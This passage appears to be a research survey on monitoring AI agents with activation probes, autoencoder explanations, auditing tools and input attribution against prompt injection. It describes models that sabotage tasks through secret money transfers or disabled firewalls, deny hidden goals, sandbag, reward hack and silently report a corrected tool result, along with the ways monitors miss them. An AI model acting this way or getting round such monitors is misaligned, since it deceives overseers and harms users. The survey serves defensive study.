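*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a learned direction, called a feature, and each *a* is its strength. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *h* accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The vector for "fixed" might be 2.1 times a feature active in text about software repairs, plus 0.8 times one active in false statements. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the second feature is strong.

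A person or a language model names each feature afterward by looking at the texts in which it is most active and describing what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the usual test of a name is how well it predicts when the feature will be active. This test can't distinguish what the feature represents from something that often occurs with it. A feature named "false statements" might actually respond to fiction about liars, and the name would look accurate until the monitor was used on a different kind of text.

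### Turning activations into sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. The software adds an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

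An auditor could insert the billing agent's activations into an oracle and ask, "Is this statement true?" The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words before or after a passage.

One test of activation oracles used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. But oracles often guess wrongly, and they give an answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a monitor could have read the transcript instead.

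A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short description. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the original *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

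error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The researchers report the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. A system that always guesses the average activation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English, so they first trained both models on written summaries and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

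In one test, researchers required Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this account.

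### Why a fluent description can be false

False statements can give the reconstructor enough information to find the right vector. In one case, an NLA's description of an activation wrongly stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, but the chronicle's title still indicated the right subject. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains the activation correctly.

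NLA descriptions often contain false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of their claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

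A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true, because a model can represent something the text never mentions. Claims about these unmentioned things are the most useful to a monitor, but they cannot be confirmed from the text.

More training may not reduce the false claims NLAs make. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

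*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an NLA's reconstructor could tell true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor matched an activation to its own description, rather than to one from a different conversation, in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher in only 60% of 35 pairs, a sample small enough that the result is compatible with guessing.

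Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line in its instructions implied that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

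They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same change would also work if the activation represented the wording of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not what the activation represents.

Descriptions of activations also tend to leave out causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) had a language model predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

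Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their general themes, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and look for confirmation from other methods. If the claim that the billing agent knew the amount was wrong appeared in an NLA description at only a single token, it would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the agent had cheated.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) substantially improved the accuracy of NLAs by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged against the text. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

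Describing every token of a long session would take too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the result. Averaging had the same problem that probes have with long inputs. A secret word that was clearest at one point in the text became harder to detect as the stretch grew longer. Signs that a model had made up a fact became easier to find with longer stretches, until the stretch extended beyond the made-up passage.

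## How much activations add to what the text already shows

A probe with a high AUROC may be of little use to an operator who already has a good text monitor, because the two may catch the same sessions. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, therefore compare a monitor that reads only text with one that also receives a probe's readings for each token:

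boost = performance with text and probe − performance with text alone.

One study found "weak but encouraging" boosts from the deception probes it tested. Other studies report anything from a large gain to a small loss. Much of the disagreement comes from how much the text monitor could read, how the researchers trained the probe, and what kind of deception they tested.

### When activations can add anything

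A model calculates its activations from the text in its context. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states the consequence as

*I*(*Y*; *A* given *O*) = 0,

where *O* is everything the model has read and written so far, *A* is its activations and *Y* is whether the session is bad. An ideal reader who had extracted everything from *O* would learn nothing more about *Y* from *A*.

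A billing agent that makes an honest mistake and one that cheats could leave identical transcripts. Their activations can differ only if the transcripts omit something, such as discarded reasoning or the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), or if the agents are different models with different weights.

A probe of the model's activations can help even when the transcript is complete, because real monitors overlook evidence and cannot repeat the model's calculation from its text. The probe can detect a conclusion that the model has already reached.

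Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowing falsehood. A *contextual falsehood* contradicts something earlier in the session. For example, if the test output shows that refunds are still rounded incorrectly but the agent says it has fixed the problem, a careful reader can catch the lie. An *introspective falsehood* depends on what the particular model believes. Most models can honestly say "I have no hidden goal", but a model that has learned one would be lying, and no one could tell from those words alone.

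### Sabotage that a careful reader could catch

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes trained on their FIBS dataset with text monitors at catching sabotage by agents in two collections of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does a job such as repaying friends after a holiday. In half of the 700 runs, its system prompt also includes an instruction to complete a secret side task, such as sending $5,000 to a particular account. BashArena has 628 tasks for agents with extensive control of a computer, with side tasks that include leaking passwords and disabling a firewall.

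In each run, a language model marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, while earlier steps and all steps in the honest runs counted as harmless. The probes scored each step by adding a follow-up question, and the text monitors gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gaps were much wider at the low false positive rates that operators need. The table compares one of the probes with a text monitor on the same BashArena steps.

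| Agent | Text monitor | AUROC, text | AUROC, probe | Bad steps caught at 1% false positives, text | The same, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.6% | 98.0% | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 76% | 92% |

The researchers set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives, so both sets of detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

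The results were closer on SHADE-Arena. With Kimi K3 as the agent and a false positive rate of 1%, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of bad steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent and a false positive rate of 5%, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% and the best probe caught 78.9%.

Safety filters also put some text monitors at a disadvantage unrelated to their ability to judge transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5's filter blocked about half of the Qwen agent's bad steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. The researchers counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion score, so no threshold could bring the monitor's false positive rate down to 1%. A developer monitoring its own agents could presumably turn such a filter off.

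A more serious limitation is that the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the activations came from a context that included the system prompt, which described the side task. In one run, the agent reasoned that it needed to "be subtle about this side task" and then scheduled a $5,000 transfer labelled as resort fees. A probe would have added little to a monitor that could read either the reasoning or the prompt.

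The probes cannot have succeeded just by detecting the system prompt, because the early steps of the sabotage runs had the same prompt and counted as harmless. They had to react when the sabotage began. But the model being monitored had a description of the side task in its context and could compare its actions with it. A model that had developed a harmful aim of its own would have no such description.

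The researchers withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less informative in future models. Their results are good evidence that probes can beat action-only monitors, but don't show how much a probe would add to a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) reports tests of linear probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The researchers then filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, as is standard when testing monitors that read outputs. The probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 percentage points.

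Researchers also trained models to show bias or sandbag without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 58%, compared with 74% in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 51%, barely better than chance, compared with 89%. Much of what the probes had detected was therefore in text that a monitor could have read directly.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the text monitor the same visible history as the model, which makes the comparison more even. It covers three tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model will refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output. The table shows detection rates at thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

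| Task | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Refusals | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Planted instructions | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Adding activations helped most on the first task, where the text monitor was a simple word-based classifier. On the other two, the text monitor also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. This pattern is consistent with a probe adding less when the text monitor is stronger. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and the third had only 38 positive cases, so its detection rates amount to one or two cases each.

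A threshold can also produce more false positives on new material than intended. In the planted-instructions task, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false positive rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20% on the test cases, whether the monitor read text, activations or both.

In a fourth test, on agents using a web browser, the study could not set a threshold because it had only 23 harmless examples. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false positive rate is above *α* is at most (1 − *α*)^*m*. The operator therefore needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, and 299 to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1%.

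### When the same words are a lie from only one model

Text monitors have the least evidence when a statement's honesty depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, only one of which had been trained to have it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

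The probe was tested on eight models with hidden goals or beliefs. Its AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of them, and 81% and 83% on two that concealed a belief about the user's gender. It could barely classify the denials of the eighth, which had learned to underperform in mathematics.

A much simpler signal did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Getting these two probabilities requires more access than reading the transcript but much less than reading activations.

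Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. The probes had AUROCs of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. The researchers assumed that the overseer's only text monitors were models with the same censorship, which would not flag the statements. But they produced their labels with Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads text and does not share the censorship, so an overseer with access to Claude would have had much less need for a probe.

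Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report much weaker results for probes. They trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs or goals and deny them. One learned to believe that the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate *D* and the share of honest cases left alone:

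balanced accuracy = (*D* + 1 − *F*) / 2.

Two probes for detecting lies scored lower on models trained to lie than on models that lied because of a prompt. A probe design from earlier work fell from 85% to 52%, where guessing scores 50%. A new probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 82% on the trained models.

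The test favored the chain-of-thought monitor. To confirm that a model believed the opposite of what it said, the researchers kept only cases in which its written reasoning revealed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid, because anyone building a test for lies must first detect the lies in some other way.

The probes failed partly because of their thresholds. The older design still had an AUROC of 75% on the trained models, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and that threshold did not suit the new cases. To set one that caught the missed lies, an operator would have needed labelled examples from models of this kind.

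Hollinsworth and colleagues retested seven of these models with a larger probe trained on FIBS. Its median AUROC was 94%, compared with 75% for Cooney's best probe. They estimate that the probe's design accounts for about 9 points of the 19-point gap. They did not separate the causes of the rest, but training data is a likely one. Cooney's probe was trained on answers about which country a famous city is in, while FIBS draws on 28 families of examples.

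Readable evidence may have helped the larger probe here too, because it read activations from a context that included the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning showed the hidden goal. When they removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the median for the same seven models was about 90%. Most of the improvement over Cooney's probe therefore seems to remain without the readable reasoning.

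The kind of deception also matters. Sandbagging produced the worst result both for Hollinsworth and colleagues and for the linear probes after their textual evidence was removed. Some scores may also be low because the models were not lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of test models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some may just have learned to produce a false sentence in response to a particular question.

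Even a probe that measured belief perfectly in one setting might miss a goal that is active only in another, as with the model that promoted Bird Labs only to business customers. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors fall far short of supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They think detectors could more plausibly contribute evidence to a wider investigation. If a person or another system follows up a live monitor's alarms, the monitor needs only that kind of evidence from a detector.

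Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, may or may not be visible in the transcript. The billing agent's changed test is visible. But a model that copies a solution from memory may write the same code as one that works it out, and then the transcript would not show which had happened.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open-weight models and three sets of agent tasks. It defines reward hacking broadly, counting copied solutions and reasoning about hidden tests. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished cheating from ordinary work. They averaged the activations for each group in a set of simple coding examples and subtracted one average from the other.

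The researchers searched internet text for passages where this direction was strongest to check what it represented. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing model that hid information it would need later. These examples suggest the direction represents something broader than suspicious code.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, says its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed. This alone does not show that probes improve detection, because almost any second monitor will catch some cases the first missed, if only by flagging more sessions. A better test is whether the two together catch more than the chain-of-thought monitor would alone at the same overall false positive rate.

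### Searching for a fault nobody has described

A probe looks for a property that somebody has already defined, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools help an investigator find out. Each test model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers combined two methods of training in each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

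The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

The three most successful tools used only text. Each had another language model write many varied inputs and returned the target model's responses.

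| What the tool made the target model do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue raw text, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Begin its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |

These methods can reveal what a model has learned without asking it directly. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When such a model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue. The methods don't need activations, but they require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window provides.

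Five other tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, read or altered activations. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

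The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. One model wrote the expected test answers directly into its code, a form of cheating close to the billing agent's. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and never tested for the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder did help it find another model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but it found the bias in 15 runs with two of the text tools.

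These results do not contradict the FIBS study, because the tasks were different. Hollinsworth and colleagues knew what they were looking for and trained probes to detect it, while Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator general-purpose tools and asked it to name the fault. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. AuditBench's main tests also used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found unreliable at reporting on itself, so some models may have had a hidden habit but no belief about it for a tool to detect.

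Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, so they might be better suited to an open-ended search if people could tell which descriptions were true. In Denamganaï's test, an autoencoder's reconstructor barely separated true descriptions from slightly false ones, even with the real activation for comparison. A person would have only the descriptions and might well do worse.

However, Denamganaï created every false claim by adding something that was not in the conversation, so a monitor with the transcript could in principle have caught them all. The test therefore could not show an advantage of activations over text. It also did not cover claims about what a model was planning or concealing, the ones an auditor would most want to check.

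### Requiring two signals to agree

A probe that catches no additional bad sessions can still be useful if it rules out false alarms. The company in the earlier example has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. Its text monitor and its probe each catch 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Either one alone would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

Suppose the company raises an alarm only when both monitors flag a session. If their errors are independent, the results are

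true alarms = 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

The company loses nine detections, but the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.9% to 45%.

In practice, the two monitors' errors are unlikely to be independent. A security specialist testing a company's defences may use the same commands as an attacker, and both monitors could flag the session for that reason. If *c* is the chance that the probe also flags a harmless session that the text monitor has flagged, the number of false alarms is 9,999 × *c*. The table keeps the true alarms at 81 for simplicity, although they could rise to 90 if the monitors also tend to miss the same bad sessions.

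| *c* | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | about 100 | 45% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

An overlap of only 10% removes most of the gain. Evidence that probes partly respond to readable text is a reason to expect some overlap. In the planted-instructions test, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught the same positive cases at thresholds meant to allow 10% false positives.

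An operator can estimate *c* by running both monitors on sessions it believes are harmless. It should then compare the pair with the text monitor alone at a stricter threshold. If the text monitor could still catch 81 bad sessions while raising only 500 false alarms, a pair with 10% overlap would be worse, because it would raise about 1,000. A second text monitor with a different prompt or model might also make different mistakes from the first, and it would not need access to activations.

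## Tracing which inputs caused an output

An agent that emails a customer list to an outside address may be following its user's request or an instruction hidden in a web page. The email could be identical in both cases, so screening its content is not enough to tell them apart, as *AgentSentry* (2026) points out. Input attribution addresses this by scoring how much each instruction, document or hint contributed to the agent's action.

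### Removing a passage

The most direct method, leave-one-out, removes one passage and checks how much less likely the same output becomes. For an output *Y*, a context *C* and a passage *X*,

contribution of *X* = log *P*(*Y* given *C*) − log *P*(*Y* given *C* without *X*).

The software feeds the model the original output and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to each token, so the model doesn't need to write a new answer.

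Suppose an agent reads a web page and then decides to send an email. The decision has a log-probability of −0.5 with the page in its context and −6.0 without it, so the page contributed −0.5 − (−6.0) = 5.5. These are natural logarithms, so the page raised the probability of sending the email from 0.25% to 61%, making it about 245 times as likely.

This score is more informative when compared with the score for the user's request. If removing the request lowers the log-probability only to −1.5, the request contributed 1.0, much less than the page. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) bases an alarm on this comparison. When an agent proposes a risky action, the software scores the user's request and each tool result, dividing each score by the number of tokens in the action. By default, it flags any tool result that scores higher than the request. Another model then removes instructions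 from the flagged text, and the agent chooses its action again.

### Gradients, attention and random removals

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every passage. Gradient methods instead measure how sharply the output's log-probability responds to tiny changes in the vector *x*ᵢ that represents input token *i*. A simple score adds up the absolute values of the gradient:

score of *i* = ‖∂ log *P*(*Y*) / ∂*x*ᵢ‖₁.

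A tiny change can be misleading. Suppose an output equals *x* up to a maximum of 1, and *x* is 2. The gradient is 0, although reducing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the real input:

score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*,

where *F* is the output being explained, here the log-probability. In the small example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). If replacing the web page with a neutral baseline also lowered the email's log-probability to −6.0, the scores within the page would total 5.5.

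Attention weights control how much information each token takes from earlier ones. A model calculates them in several parallel "heads" in each layer. A simple attention score averages the weights between an input token *i* and the output tokens:

score of *i* = (1 / (*L* × *H* × |*Y*|)) × Σ *a*(*l*, *h*, *i*, *j*),

where the sum covers all *L* layers, *H* heads and |*Y*| output tokens. This takes only one run, but much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the others are noisy. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, therefore average only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. They repeat the calculation on 30 random selections of passages, because several copies of an instruction would otherwise divide the attention between them.

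Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many random sets of sentences and fit a linear model to the results:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Here *P* is the probability of the original response, *v* is 1 for a sentence that is kept and 0 for one that is removed, and *w* is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most scores to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

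### Access and accuracy

Gradients and attention weights come from inside the model. Leave-one-out and ContextCite need only repeated queries, but each query must return the probability of a chosen output, which commercial services typically do not provide.

A smaller open model can stand in for the agent's own model. Kim and colleagues found that stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks on an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. However, *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that attributions become less faithful as the stand-in gets smaller. Wang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to trace attacks on GPT-5. Removing the five passages it ranked highest cut the attacks' success rate from 60% to zero.

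A business or an outside auditor can trace which inputs caused an output using only the transcript and a downloadable model. But that model is a stand-in for the agent's own, so its scores reflect only the text and not the agent's weights.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods by hiding five copies of an instruction in documents averaging about 11,000 words. Each method had to identify the five 100-word passages that contributed most to the answer. *AttnTrace* later repeated the comparison and added its own method.

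| Method | Access needed | Named passages that held the instruction | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | Text | 22% | 2 |
| Simple gradient | Internals | 6% | 9 |
| Average attention | Internals | 77% | 2 |
| AttnTrace | Internals | 99% | 22 |
| Each passage on its own | Output probabilities | 94% | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | Output probabilities | 17% | 192 |
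| ContextCite | Output probabilities | 72% | 411 |
| TracLLM | Output probabilities | 94% | 404 |

TracLLM scores groups of passages, discards the lower-scoring groups and splits the rest until single passages remain. ContextCite was slow in the comparison with TracLLM because the researchers gave it 500 removals to match TracLLM's running time. In its developers' own tests, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

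### Why the scores can mislead

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others. The same would happen if two web pages both told the agent to send the email. Removing either page might lower the log-probability only from −0.5 to −0.6, so each would score 0.1, even though removing both would lower it to −6.0.

Shapley values correct for this by averaging a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. A page adds 5.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so each page scores

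(5.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 2.75,

and the two scores add up to 5.5. With many passages there are far too many orders to try, so researchers sample some of them, which is still slow. Testing each passage on its own is much faster, but fails when two passages work only together. For example, one might tell the model to print Bob's favourite phrase while the other says what that phrase is.

Removing text can also create an unusual input, such as a conversation in which the model refers to a document that isn't there, so the fall in probability may partly reflect the odd input. Wang and colleagues also found that the order in which passages are added back to the context can dilute an important passage's score, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions.

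The agent's own reasoning can hide the influence of a passage. If the agent has written "the page asks me to email the list", removing the page leaves the instruction in its context, and the page's score will be too low. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when agents repeated an attack after the software had cleaned the page. Blanking out the reasoning written since the agent read the page cut average attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%.

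Two methods may also give similar results on one model and different results on another. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. An investigator can compare two methods by removing each method's top-ranked passages in turn and checking which removal lowers the output's probability more.

### Influence is different from permission

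Attribution has produced strong results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one set of shopping tasks, attackers adapted their instructions to the conversation and succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended agent. Kim and colleagues' attribution-based defence reduced this to 4%. When there was no attack, the defended agent took 1.38 times as long as the undefended one and completed 71% of its tasks instead of 74%.

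But agents often need outside information. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user might include Alice's account number or leave the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The transfer is the same and equally authorised in both cases, but the tool's output contributes more to it in the second.

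The researchers built 24 pairs of cases like this and rebuilt the CausalArmor score from its published description. Moving the required detail from the user's request to a tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs with both scoring models, Llama and Gemma. With Llama, this harmless change moved the score by 1.18 on average, while switching to an unauthorised action moved it by a further 0.53. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

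The billing agent could cause the same confusion. A high score for the comment about changing expected values would show that the agent relied on it, but not whether the company wanted agents to follow such comments.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to separate information from instructions in outside text. It reruns the agent on a version of the text that keeps the facts but weakens anything resembling a command, and blocks the original action if the agent no longer proposes a similar one. The software doesn't need access to the model's internals or output probabilities, and it roughly doubles token use. In tests, it stopped every fixed attack, though attacks optimised against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

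AttriGuard did less well on Ahad and colleagues' matched cases. It blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In more than half of the unauthorised runs, the second run produced the same action, so AttriGuard allowed it. But in live runs on 14 tasks with conflicting instructions, AttriGuard cut the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24% to 3%.

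### Detecting exposure with a probe

A probe can detect an injected instruction before the agent acts on it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an attack. The probes used activations from just before the model began its reply. The best probes had AUROCs of 93.4% to 97.9% on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all absent from training. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test data.

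The labels record whether the model was exposed to an attack, regardless of whether it obeyed. This matters because models often followed attacks that were detectable from their activations. On a difficult set of tasks, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. When a high probe score triggered a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell to 2.9%.

A probe takes much less compute than repeated removals, but this one does not show which sentence contained the attack or whether it influenced the action. Attribution can help with both, though only after the agent has proposed an action. An operator could run the probe on every step and use attribution only on the steps it flags. The injected text is also in the transcript, so a good text monitor might catch the same attacks.

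### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Researchers can use the same comparison to check whether a model's written reasoning is complete. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual test, in which the reasoning counts as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer to A but the reasoning never mentions the hint.

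Suppose a model chooses A in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint's contribution is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. The model must generate new reasoning in each run. If the researchers deleted the hint but kept reasoning that already argued for A, the model might still choose A 79% of the time, and the hint's measured contribution would be close to zero.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of the cases it classified. A monitor with access to the chain of thought could catch many of these without attribution. Attribution is more useful when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint either, but someone still has to judge whether it does, and judges can disagree. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

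A model's failure to mention a hint does not prove that its stated reasons are false, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. The hint might draw the model's attention to an answer that the model then supports with a sound argument. To investigate this, *Thought Branches* (2025) regenerates the reasoning from different points to find which sentences the hint made more likely and how those sentences changed the answer.

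In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which passage might be acting as a hint. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) narrows the search by first looking for the part of a session, such as a tool result, that sharply raised the likelihood of the action, and then scoring the sentences within that part.

### Giving attributions to a monitor

Few studies have measured how much attributions help a monitor, and the clearest comparisons cover only prompt injection. In the AttnTrace study, Wang and colleagues tested two existing detectors on whole long documents and on only the three passages with the highest attribution scores from each. Against the simplest attack, using only those passages raised one detector's AUROC from 70% to 95%. Against four of the other five attacks, that detector already reached at least 98% on the whole document. The second detector flagged every long document when it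 read the full text, harmless or not. When it read only the selected passages, it flagged 6% of the harmless documents but missed up to 21% of attacks.

The gain was smaller with a stronger monitor. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to select three extracts from the context and gives them to a language model with written rules on what counts as an injection. On a standard set of agent tasks, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time whether the monitor read the extracts or the whole context. On six collections of long documents, using the extracts reduced the success rate of direct attacks by up to seven percentage points, but made no difference on two of the collections. Each check took about eight seconds.

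Much of the benefit may come from giving the monitor less to read. For example, the excerpts that Arike and colleagues used improved sabotage detection without attribution scores. There seems to be no comparable measurement of attribution for sabotage or reward hacking. The cause of these behaviors may lie in the model's training, in which case no passage in its context would receive a high score.

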